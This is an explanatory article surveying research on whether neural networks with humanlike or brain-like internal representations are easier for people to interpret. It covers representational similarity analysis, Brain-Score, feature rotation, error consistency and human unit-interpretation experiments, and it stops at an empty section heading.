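# Do AI models with humanlike internal representations explain themselves better to people?

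## What "humanlike" and "better explainer" mean

Some artificial neural networks organise information much as people do. They place a moth near a butterfly and far from a lorry, or they fail on the same blurred photographs that people get wrong. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied such resemblances for years, partly to learn about the mind. The resemblances also raise the practical question of whether people find a model easier to understand, predict, learn from and use when its internal representations are like their own. Few experiments have tested this directly. Most are recent, and most concern images.

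A classifier that sorts photographs into butterflies and moths shows why humanlike representations might lead to better explanations. A common way to justify the label "moth" is to show the user the training image of a moth that the classifier places closest to the photograph. *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a highly accurate network whose closest match looks unlike the photograph to a person. The label may well be right, but the match is of little use as a justification because the classifier's measure of similarity differs from the person's.

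### Representations and features

That disagreement arises inside the network. Before producing an output, a network turns each input into a pattern of numbers, called its internal representation, and "closest" means having the most similar pattern. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) describe brains in the same way in *Representational geometry*. The activity of each neuron in a region is one coordinate, so each thing a person sees corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and things that evoke similar activity are close together.

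Researchers describe what an activation pattern contains by breaking it into features, which are directions in the representation that respond to something in the input, such as fur or the rim of a wheel. They usually consider single units poor features because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network meant to solve this problem. It learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a much longer list of features, only a few of which may be active at once. Researchers hope this makes each feature respond to only one kind of thing. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) splits activations of 768 numbers into 7,680 features and allows 38 to be active at a time. People then try to name each feature by looking at the images that activate it most strongly, though sometimes they can't.

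### Four kinds of human data

Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, define representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree. They note that object-recognition models that perform better often match human judgments worse, so alignment has to be measured separately from accuracy. Researchers measure it using four kinds of human data.

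Researchers measure how humanlike a model is in several ways. They can record brain activity while people or monkeys view the same images as the model, then test how well the model's internal values predict the neural responses. They can also compare the model with people's judgments of which things are alike, often collected using triplets, where a person picks the odd one out of three images or chooses which of two is closer to a third. Other tests check whether the model gets the same images wrong as people do, or compare the parts of an image that people look at with the parts that most affect the model's output.

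In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) used 4.7 million human similarity judgments, in which people picked the odd one out of three images from a set of 1,854 object images. They gave a neural network the same task by pairing the two images with the most similar activation patterns and treating the third as the network's odd one out.

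Error patterns and attention maps measure a model's internal representations only indirectly. Error patterns describe only the model's outputs, and attention maps show which pixels influence those outputs, so two networks with quite different internal representations could score the same on either measure. Writers who call a model "human-aligned" therefore need to name the measure they mean each time.

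### Representational similarity analysis on four photographs

A brain region and a network layer have different numbers of parts, and nobody knows which neuron should correspond to which unit. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by comparing the distances between activity patterns instead of the patterns themselves. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe recording the pattern for each item, filling a table with the distance between every pair of items, and then correlating that table with the other system's table.

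In an invented example, people see four photographs: a brown moth, an orange butterfly, a dead leaf and an orange flower. They rate how different each pair is on a scale from 0 to 10. A toy model has two units, with activations of (1, 5) for the moth, (6, 6) for the butterfly, (1, 3) for the leaf and (8, 3) for the flower. The distance between two photographs is the sum of the differences on the two units, so moth to leaf is 0 + 2 = 2 and moth to butterfly is 5 + 1 = 6. (Real studies often use one minus the correlation between two patterns, but the logic is the same.) The people's ratings and the model's distances each form a four-by-four grid. The diagonal is all zeros and half of the grid repeats the other half, so each grid can be reduced to six numbers.

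| Pair | Distance, people | Distance, model | Rank, people | Rank, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moth and butterfly | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Leaf and flower | 3 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Butterfly and flower | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Moth and leaf | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Butterfly and leaf | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Moth and flower | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 |

A rank correlation then compares the two orderings. The squared differences in rank add to 4 + 4 + 1 + 9 = 18, and the standard formula gives 1 − (6 × 18) / (6 × 35), or about 0.49. A value of 1 means identical orderings, 0 means no relation, and −1 means reversed orderings.

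The toy model is moderately humanlike on this measure. It matches people on which pairs are furthest apart but differs on which pair is closest, which is what matters for an explanation by example. People place the moth nearest to a butterfly, while the model places it nearest to a dead leaf. The 0.49 alone doesn't show where the model and people differ.

The score also depends heavily on the items. If a lorry and a bus replaced the leaf and the flower, the two orderings might agree almost perfectly although neither system had changed. Small sets also make the score coarse. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) gives a formula for the spacing between possible scores, which is 0.057 with four items, so the score can't show a smaller difference between two models. The paper also applied three standard formulas, including representational similarity analysis, to twenty-seven representations,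 and the formulas ranked them alike. Much of that agreement came from the wide gap between trained models and simple controls, and it held only while other choices, such as what to compare, stayed fixed.

### The measures disagree with one another

These kinds of data often favour different models, so "humanlike" may not name a single property. *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared vision models' rankings on every pair of measures in Brain-Score, a public benchmark that combines neural and behavioural tests. Across 80 models with scores on all 69 measures, the average correlation between rankings was 0.198, and some pairs of measures correlated negatively. The two models at the top of the overall table ranked 71st and 75th on the neural scores alone.

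For 42 models, the comparison also included odd-one-out judgments and human attention maps. The attention-map scores did not correlate significantly with any other measure. The odd-one-out scores correlated more strongly with the match to V1, the first visual area of the cortex, than with other behavioural tests. This is strange because the odd-one-out task seems to be about what objects are.

Ahlert and colleagues conclude that likeness to human perception has several dimensions, provided that all the measures are sound. Some of them may not be. If most models score about the same on a measure, their ranking on it is close to random and won't correlate with their rankings on other measures. Brain scores seem to have this weakness. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that several models are effectively tied with the best one for most brain regions, and *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*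 (2026) describes cases where trained and randomly initialised networks predict brain responses about equally well. Noise therefore probably explains some of the low correlation, though it is hard to say how much.

The measures sometimes agree. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) covers nine models that were trained further to match human similarity judgments. The training also improved their predictions of recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of visual processing. But a match on one measure is at best weak evidence of a match on another, so "humanlike models explain themselves better" is several hypotheses.

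### What would make an explanation better

"Better" is just as ambiguous. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that researchers often conflate. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the model's output. It is plausible if it looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

The moth classifier can supply either one without the other. Show the user the training image that lies closest in the classifier's own representation, and the explanation is faithful but, for the reason already given, implausible. Now let a second network pick the image, one that has learned only to mimic human judgments of similarity. The user sees a fine lookalike and nods. Yet the second network had no part in choosing the label, so the explanation is plausible and unfaithful, and Liu and colleagues call this persuasion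 rather than justification. (Even the first image is faithful only up to a point. It shows where the classifier's representation puts the photograph, and leaves open what about the wings put it there.)

An explanation's plausibility is also a poor guide to whether the model is right. In *HIVE* (2021), which tested visual explanations with human participants, people found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing.

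Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's behaviour after seeing an explanation. Experimenters can test it by showing someone the input and the explanation and asking them to guess the output. A correct explanation may fail this test. *ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) describes a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. In one review, the word "memorable" contributed 0.48 towards a positive verdict, on a scale that runs to 1. A reader would naturally infer that more positive words, such as "flawless", contribute at least as much. In the test data, this rule held for 3.1% of the words it covered. To make it right about 90% of the time, Zhou and colleagues had to widen the predicted range to between −0.01 and 1, which is so broad that the rule predicts almost nothing.

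An explanation can also be better in the sense that people make better decisions with it than without it, which is the aim of decision support. An explanation can be useful in this way without being faithful at all. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the output.

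Finally, a persuasive explanation moves a person towards a conclusion whether or not the conclusion is right. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, uses the word more broadly, for any explanation that gives up some accuracy about the model to suit its audience. Cutting a decision tree from forty levels to ten so that someone can read it would count. Few people would object to that; the objection is to persuasion that isn't labelled as such. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) even treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

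Herman warns that people understand and trust models that match their expectations, so people who rate explanations in a study may favor those that match their own mistaken picture of the problem. A humanlike model could do well in such a study for that reason alone. Ratings of how clear or convincing an explanation seems are therefore weak evidence here, and tests of prediction or decision accuracy are stronger evidence.

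### Why resemblance might help

In *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths argue that the degree of alignment between two agents affects how well they communicate, understand each other's decisions, and predict what the other will do.

Humanlike representations could improve explanations in at least two ways. First, people have words for the categories they share, so a feature that groups things as people do tends to be easy to name, while a feature that responds to moths, leaves and some kinds of carpet is not. Second, if a model confuses the same things people confuse, users can foresee its errors more easily, because they can treat their own hesitation over a picture as a sign that the model may be wrong about it.

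Some evidence supports the part about names. Colin and colleagues showed participants example images for features from six vision models, then asked them either to click where the feature would respond in a new image or to describe it in words. They analysed responses from 377 people. People located features more accurately in models that agreed more with human judgments about broad categories, with a rank correlation of 0.84. This coarse-grained alignment was measured on THINGS, a large set of similarity judgments. Neither fine-grained alignment, which is agreement about small visual differences, nor agreement with human attention maps showed a significant relation.

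This is encouraging for one version of the hypothesis and discouraging for two others, but it rests on only six models. On a second dataset, the coarse-grained correlation with the clicking task fell to 0.71 and was no longer significant. A simpler property, how tightly a feature's activity concentrates in one part of the image, had a higher correlation of 0.91. The study did not test whether making a model more humanlike makes its features clearer, so alignment may just accompany whatever does make them clearer.

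There is also reason to doubt that making a model more humanlike always helps. In an analysis of almost 500 vision models, Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that models with either high or low alignment with people were better at learning new categories from very few examples than models with medium alignment. This result concerns how efficiently models learn, and people's understanding of the models may not follow the same pattern.

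### Why resemblance might mislead

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that people start by assuming a model will decide as they would, then compare its explanation with the one they would have given. The theory takes the form of Bayes' rule. A person's belief that the model chose "moth" is proportional to how likely they thought "moth" was before seeing any explanation, multiplied by how well the explanation fits the one they would give for "moth".

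To test this, they showed participants 89 images and asked which of two labels an image classifier had given each one. Without an explanation, participants picked the classifier's label in 73% of trials. The classifier had been right on only 30 of the images because the experimenters had deliberately included many of its mistakes. Other participants also saw saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced the classifier's output. The maps improved people's guesses where the classifier was wrong and slightly worsened them where it was right.

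People's tendency to project their own reasoning onto a model can support either side. If the model really does decide as people do, projection lets users predict it correctly without extra effort. If it only resembles them, projection fails on exactly the inputs where users need a warning, and an explanation that looks human makes the failure harder to notice.

People also project their own preferences onto chatbots. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had people make economic choices, such as ones about risk or generosity, and then paid them for accurately predicting what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's choice. Individuals' predictions also followed their own preferences, and people with more experience of such systems predicted no better.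 The experiment did not examine internal representations, so it is evidence only about how people predict a model's choices.

From this they derive that making a model more like people can leave its users worse off. Suppose a user notices only half of a model's bias. In their mathematical model, the loss from a bad choice grows with the square of the bias, so the user perceives a quarter of the true loss. Say that deciding for oneself brings a loss of 1.5 in time and mistakes, and handing the decision to the model brings a loss of 8. The user perceives the 8 as 2 and keeps the decision. If the model improves until the true loss is 4, the user perceives 1, hands the decision over, and loses 4 instead of 1.5. A large enough improvement would bring the true loss below 1.5 and fix this. The user is worse off after smaller improvements that make the perceived loss less than 1.5 while the true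 loss is still greater.

Names can mislead in a similar way. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a language model whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, object that the label encourages people to assume the unit tracks what they themselves mean by sentiment. They would use a new word instead, as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has yet worked out. They start from the premise that human and machine concepts differ, even where they seem to coincide.

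Mahner and colleagues found some support for that premise in one much-studied image network. They extracted 70 dimensions that account for its odd-one-out choices, and many, such as food, roundness, and things that are green and organic, looked as meaningful as the human ones. On closer comparison, they only approximated the human dimensions, and the network relied mostly on visual properties, while people rely mostly on meaning. People may not notice such a gap unaided. When Colin and colleagues tested six models, participants felt most confident describing DINOv2's features but were worst at locating them.

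Both arguments imply that a person will foresee the model's output when the two agree. Their predictions differ on inputs where the model departs from human judgment. To test which argument is right, an experiment must include such inputs and score what people predict or decide, rather than how well they feel they understand.

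## Networks scored against brain recordings

Brain-Score, the benchmark behind the rankings that Ahlert and colleagues compared, is the best-known way to score vision networks against brain recordings. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Brain-Score* to rank object-recognition networks by how closely they match the primate visual system. The way the score works does not guarantee that people can understand a high-scoring network.

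### How Brain-Score rates a network

The first version used data from two macaques that viewed 2,560 greyscale images, each with an object such as a face, a chair or a boat pasted onto a natural background. Electrodes recorded 88 neurons in V4, a middle stage of visual processing, and 168 in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage. Neurons are noisy, so the experimenters showed each image about 50 times, for a tenth of a second each, and averaged each neuron's firing rate.

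The next step is to run the same images through a network and record the activations in one of its layers. A linear map then predicts a neuron's firing rate from a weighted sum of the layer's units, with weights fitted to bring the sum as close as possible to the measured rate. Schrimpf and colleagues fitted the weights on some of the images and used them to predict the neuron's response to the others. The neuron's score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses on the held-out images. A region's score is the median over its neurons, averaged over several ways of dividing up the images, and each network gets the score of its best-scoring layer.

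Even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1, because part of every recording is noise. Schrimpf and colleagues estimated the ceiling by splitting the repeated showings of each image into two halves and measuring how well a neuron's responses in one half matched its responses in the other. This gave ceilings of 0.892 for V4 and 0.817 for IT. The top network, DenseNet-169, scored 0.663 and 0.606, about 74% of the ceiling in both regions. Schrimpf and colleagues reported both the neural scores and the ceilings, while some later studies report only the ratio of score to ceiling.

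The overall score is the mean of the V4 score, the IT score and a behavioural score for whether the network and people find the same images hard. DenseNet-169 scores (0.663 + 0.606 + 0.378) / 3, or 0.549. CORnet-S, a much shallower network that Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019) present in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, scores 0.544. It has only four main areas, and its designers decided in advance which brain region each one stands for. Its overall structure is therefore easier to understand than that of a network with 169 layers, but this doesn't mean anyone can say what a given unit inside it responds to.

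### Why a high score can leave the units unreadable

The linear map is the reason. Suppose a layer has two units, where *a* responds only to dog faces and *b* responds only to wheels. Replacing them with the mixtures *u* = (*a* + *b*)/√2 and *v* = (*a* − *b*)/√2 turns the axes by 45 degrees and flips one of them, but the images keep the same positions relative to one another.

| Photograph | *a* (dog face) | *b* (wheel) | *u* | *v* |
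|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Parked car | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Dog beside a car | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Empty beach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The images that activate *u* most strongly show dogs beside cars, so someone who looked at them might not expect *u* to respond to a lone wheel. The top images for *v* show dogs, so the same person would call it a dog unit, but *v* stops responding when a car is parked behind the dog.

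Replacing the clean units *a* and *b* with the mixtures *u* and *v* doesn't change the fit to the brain. If a neuron's response is 3*a* + *b*, it is also 2.83*u* + 1.41*v*, so the fitting procedure finds those weights instead. In general, *pa* + *qb* equals *u*(*p* + *q*)/√2 + *v*(*p* − *q*)/√2, so the mixtures can reproduce any prediction the clean units could make. Many studies use ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, but that sum is also unchanged (here it is 10 in both versions). Brain-Score's own procedure first compresses each layer into 1,000 principal components, which are themselves mixtures of units. Rotating the axes doesn't change these components, except possibly for their signs.

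Euclidean distances are unchanged too. The dog on the lawn and the parked car are √2 apart in both versions, so a representational similarity analysis that uses this distance gives the same result. (Some distances do depend on the axes, including the unit-by-unit sum in the earlier moth example. They still don't measure whether the axes mean anything to a person.)

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), reports the results of doing this to a real network. They used a large set of images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For each unit, they marked the image areas where its activation was in its top 0.5%. If those areas overlapped enough with the areas labelled "dog", for example, they counted the unit as a dog detector. They measured a layer's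 interpretability by the number of different concepts for which it had a detector.

They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in a late layer of AlexNet, an early image network that they had trained to recognise places. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and it fell gradually as they increased the rotation. The network could still use the rotated representation about as well. Its accuracy was 51.7% after they retrained the layers above the rotation, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without a rotation.

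The count is rough because it misses units that respond to something sensible that isn't on the list of concepts. Raters also accepted the automatic labels for that layer less often than labels written by people (71% against 91%). But a fall of 80% is too large for these flaws to explain. The experiment used no brain recordings, but it follows from algebra that rotating a layer doesn't change its score under an ordinary linear fit.

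The result is also encouraging, because training evidently tends to line up some units with things people have words for. If every direction in a representation were equally meaningful, a random rotation would not have reduced the number of detectors. How much training lines units up this way depends on details that accuracy doesn't reflect. Batch normalisation, a routine technique that rescales activations to speed up training, clearly reduced the number of detectors while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. Zhou, Bau and colleagues suspect that the technique lets the network rotate its axes freely during training.

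### Unmixing the units

One could reply that people don't have to read single units. A good sparse autoencoder should recover "dog face" and "wheel" from *u* and *v*, in principle equally well however the layer is rotated. If so, the rotation is harmless, and the important question is whether brain-like networks contain features that people find easier to understand.

Mixing may also hide how similar two systems are. Networks seem to represent more features than they have units by spreading each feature over several units, which is called superposition. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, point out that two networks could learn identical features but spread them differently. Suppose each unit in one network represents a single feature, while each unit in the other mixes *n* features equally. Then the highest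 correlation between a unit in one and a unit in the other is only 1/√*n*, which is 0.71 for mixtures of two, like *u* and *v*, and 0.58 for mixtures of three.

They tested this on brain data by training sparse autoencoders on two image networks and using the resulting features, in place of the raw units, to predict fMRI recordings from people's higher visual cortex. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue. In one representative subject, prediction improved by 13.9% for a ResNet50 and by 3.5% for a vision transformer, and the other three subjects showed similar patterns. Scores also typically rose when two networks were compared with each other. However, at a middle layer of the ResNet50, one-to-one matching got worse, and linear fits usually got worse when both networks' activations went through an autoencoder.

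The sparse autoencoders improved the linear fit, which a rotation can't do, because they set most features to zero for any given image. This gave the fit predictors that no weighted sum of the original units could supply. Longon and colleagues accept that their autoencoders might be constructing new representations and not just uncovering old ones. They also didn't ask people to name or locate the features. Their result makes it more plausible that a network's readable features and brain-like features overlap, but it isn't evidence that networks with higher brain scores have more readable features.

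### A readable program that predicts the visual cortex

Another approach is to build a model that is readable from the start and test how well it predicts brain responses. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had a language model write such a model as ordinary code. They did not let it train the model's features on data. Over 600 rounds, the language model revised the code and received a score for how well the features predicted five people's fMRI responses to photographs.

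The final program has 865 lines and performs 14 explicit computations. One measures the strength of edges at different orientations, another compares red with green and blue with yellow, and a third tracks how sharply contours bend. Together they turn each image into 9,996 numbers, and a linear fit maps those numbers to brain responses. Mehta and colleagues then froze the program and tested it on four people from a different dataset.

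The program's predictions correlated with measured responses at 0.317 in ventral visual cortex, which is important for recognising objects. The best of seven classical interpretable models reached 0.256, and a pretrained AlexNet reached 0.391. The program closed about 45% of the gap between the best classical model and AlexNet, whose features were learned rather than designed. It predicted responses in early visual cortex as well as AlexNet did.

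The least readable of these models predicts the ventral cortex best, but better prediction doesn't always require giving up readability. The program predicted better than the older interpretable models, and a person can still read it line by line. Mehta and colleagues think it trails AlexNet because its computations are only one or two stages deep, and language models can't yet write deep hierarchies of features in code.

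The evidence that the program is readable comes mainly from language models. In fresh sessions, language models given only a 185-word summary rebuilt models that scored 0.451 on the original dataset, compared with 0.488 for the program itself. This is good evidence that the summary captures most of what the program does. But a language model can use vision science from its training data to fill in what a summary leaves out, and no human participants tried to predict the program's behaviour.

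### What the scores may be measuring

Several recent papers question whether a high prediction score means that a network is brain-like. One problem is the choice of ceiling against which scores are judged. Splitting a neuron's responses into halves shows how consistent that neuron is, but even another monkey's brain wouldn't predict it perfectly. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose counting a model as brain-like if it differs from brains no more than brains differ from one another. On the macaque recordings behind the original Brain-Score, models already reach about 90% of the agreement between animals, which leaves little room to distinguish good models. In other brain areas, such as part of the primate frontal cortex, the best models fall far short of the agreement between animals.

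Human fMRI recordings have a similar problem. *Only Brains Align with Brains* compared 47 models with recordings of ten people watching short videos. In almost every region, the best models predicted a person's responses at least as well as another person's brain did. The paper therefore adds a stricter test, which is whether a model reproduces how closely each region of the visual cortex resembles the others. This profile is very stable from one person to the next, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce it, including models that had seemed equivalent on the usual scores. The paper concludes that prediction may be enough for choosing a useful tool, but claims about how the brain computes need stronger evidence.

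More capable models are also becoming worse matches for brain recordings. In 2018 Schrimpf and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, correlated with the overall Brain-Score at 0.92 among networks below 70% accuracy. Above 70%, they found no significant relation. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that the relation between accuracy and fit to IT recordings has since turned negative. They found the same reversal when they tested hundreds of networks on a second set of IT recordings, from monkeys looking at different parts of natural scenes. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people at labelling the images, matched the monkeys' neurons about as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. The relation also reversed in a comparison with the image regions that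 people consider important.

A saturated benchmark could explain why scores stopped rising, but it wouldn't by itself make them fall. Linsley and colleagues suggest that the strongest networks have found visual strategies that primates don't use. Longon and colleagues speculate instead that the best networks may pack more features into each unit, which would make their likeness to the brain harder to detect. If Linsley and colleagues are right, developers can't expect better performance to make networks more brain-like. They would have to train for that likeness deliberately to get any benefit it has for explanation.

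A language model's features may predict brain activity for reasons that have nothing to do with language. Mehta and colleagues found an example when they applied their method to fMRI recordings of a person listening to stories. The program's score jumped from 0.067 to 0.104. They could read the code, and saw that the new features encoded only how far into the story each word came. Position alone scored about 0.090, while the features of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, scored 0.079. The average response started high and ended low in every scan, whatever the story was about. After they trimmed the ends of the scans, features based on word meaning predicted the responses about as well as GPT-2 XL did.

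Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, looked for this kind of problem systematically in three sets of recordings. In 196 of 414 comparisons, a language model's features predicted brain activity better than a baseline of nuisance factors. Jia also compared the models with controls that should carry little or no relevant information about language, such as random features of the same size or the model's own features shifted in time. No model beat both the baseline and the best control. Jia combined this test with three others, and none of the 146 final comparisons passed any of them.

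Such a strict procedure might reject everything, so Jia checked that it could also return a positive result. It detected an artificial signal planted in simulated data and, in one dataset, the similarity between repeated recordings from the same brains. The conclusion applies only to the models and recordings Jia analysed, and few of the recordings had everything needed for the full set of tests. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a positive prediction score as proof that a language model and a brain organise language alike.

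### Does training on brain data make a network easier to interpret?

No published controlled study with human participants answers this question. Researchers tend to treat its two halves separately. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues list fine-tuning on brain data as a way to make AI systems more robust and better at doing what people intend. They list using neuroscience methods to interpret networks as a separate proposal, and describe many of the proposals as embryonic. More research exists on how other kinds of human data affect the match between models and brains. For example, *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) found that one method of fitting models to human similarity judgments improved the decoding of images from brain activity.

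The closest attempt is Pogoncheff's four-week course project from 2024, *Can Neural Encoding Strategies in Humans be Useful for AI Alignment?* In the full write-up, *Towards Behavioral-Alignment via Representation Alignment*, Pogoncheff trained a small image classifier, a ResNet-18, to sort tiny pictures into ten categories. Pogoncheff then fine-tuned a copy to predict fMRI activity in the V4 area of people looking at photographs, while trying to preserve its ability to classify the original pictures.

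The study used an automated index to measure interpretability. The index calculates how different the images that most strongly activate a unit look from one another, on the assumption that a unit with similar-looking top images is easier to understand. The average score fell from 0.354 to 0.322 after the fine-tuning, a statistically significant improvement. Classification accuracy fell from 93.25% to 87.43%.

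This evidence is weak, and Pogoncheff calls it preliminary. It concerns one small network, and no person tried to interpret either version. The index comes from *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), which checked it against experiments where people saw the images that activated a unit most and least, then picked which of two new images would activate it. Colin and colleagues have since found a flaw in that task. When they replaced the most activating images with uninformative ones, people still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. People could apparently work out the answer from the images that activated the unit least.

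The index also scores individual units, so a change of axes could alter it without affecting how well the layer predicts the brain. The fine-tuning exposed the network to both new photographs and brain data, and either could have changed its units. Fine-tuning another copy on the same photographs with shuffled brain responses would have separated the two effects, but the project did not include this control.

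## Nine image classifiers and human error patterns

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well more than 1,900 people understood single units in nine image classifiers. Their study was earlier and much larger than Pogoncheff's project, in which no one tried to interpret the units. They judged how humanlike a network is by its behaviour, without brain recordings. They reasoned in part that a network whose decisions resemble people's may rely on the same things in an image as people do, which should make its units easier to understand, but they found no sign that more humanlike networks had more understandable units.

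### Error consistency

Two observers can both label 80% of images correctly and still fail on completely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore proposed a measure called error consistency. It shows whether two observers fail on the same images more often than they would by chance, and it uses a statistic known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

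Two observers agree on an image if both label it correctly or both get it wrong, even if their wrong labels differ. Expected agreement is how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated.

Suppose a person and a model each label 100 photographs, and each gets 80 right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the photographs and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so expected agreement is 0.68. Now suppose they are both right on 72 photographs and both wrong on 12. Observed agreement is then 0.84, and κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. When two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of answers, here half, that one would have to copy from the other to produce this much agreement while answering the rest independently.

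A high κ would help someone predict a model's mistakes. In the example, the model fails on 12 of the 20 photographs that the person gets wrong (60%), but on only 8 of the 80 that the person gets right (10%). If κ were 0, it would fail on 20% of each group.

Real values can be much lower. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The average κ was 0.331 between two people, but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard image network. It was 0.066 between a person and CORnet-S, the shallow network with one area for each brain region, while κ between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 was 0.711. If a person and a model were both 80% accurate, a κ of 0.068 would mean that the model fails on about 25% of the images the person gets wrong and 19% of the rest, so finding an image difficult would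 barely help the person predict whether the model will fail on it.

κ also depends on how accurate the two observers are. If the person is right 80% of the time and the model 95%, they can agree on at most 85% of images, while expected agreement is 77%. That limits κ to 0.35, even if the model fails only on images that the person also gets wrong. A model that never fails gets a κ of 0. So an accurate model can look less humanlike just because it makes few mistakes.

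### How humanlike were the nine models?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel took their ranking from a benchmark by Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. In a laboratory, 90 people sorted images into 16 categories, such as chair or dog, after seeing each image for a fifth of a second. The 17 sets of images included sketches, silhouettes, and photographs with noise or altered contrast. The benchmark ranks each model on error consistency, observed agreement, and how close its accuracy is to people's, then averages the three ranks. A model can therefore move up the ranking by being right about as often as people, even if it fails on different images.

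The 52 models in the benchmark mostly made the same mistakes as one another. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, made the most humanlike errors, but averaged over all 17 sets, even the best models matched people's errors much less consistently than people matched each other's. The nine models in the 2023 study probably cover only a small part of the range between an ordinary network and a person, which makes any benefit of being humanlike harder to detect.

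The ranking is also imprecise. Klein and Brendel, who both worked on the 2023 study, later calculated confidence intervals for the benchmark's error-consistency scores with other colleagues. Each model's interval overlapped with those of the models ranked next to it. When they repeatedly resampled the data, the broad order was fairly stable, and the average rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.88. People also clearly remained more consistent with one another than with models. The data can separate the top of the ranking from the bottom, but many of the differences in between may be noise.

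### Guessing what activates a unit

The 2023 study measured how well people understand a unit using a task from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020). One side of the screen shows nine reference images that activate the unit very strongly, and the other shows nine that activate it least. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each extreme, and the participant picks the one that should activate the unit strongly. A participant who guesses will be right 50% of the time on average.

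The reference images can be natural photographs or synthetic images. To make a synthetic image, a program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. This technique, called feature visualisation, was meant to isolate what a unit responds to, since photographs of birds don't show whether the unit detects feathers, beaks or sky. But when Borowski and colleagues tested units from GoogLeNet, an early image network, people chose correctly 92% of the time with natural references and 82% with synthetic ones. Without references, they were close to chance.

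Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel scaled this up to 767 units. Their networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. They included convolutional networks and vision transformers, and two had learned from 400 million images instead of about one million. The researchers collected 133,310 responses from online workers and analysed the 76,000 that passed their quality checks. About 30 people saw each unit.

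With natural references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Most differences between models were not statistically significant. The researchers decided before the main experiment that a gap of 10 percentage points would matter in practice, and they report no practically relevant differences. Larger networks and larger training sets didn't improve the scores. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, with no corresponding change in the scores. Models that ranked as more humanlike on the benchmark didn't have more understandable units either.

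### Less extreme photographs

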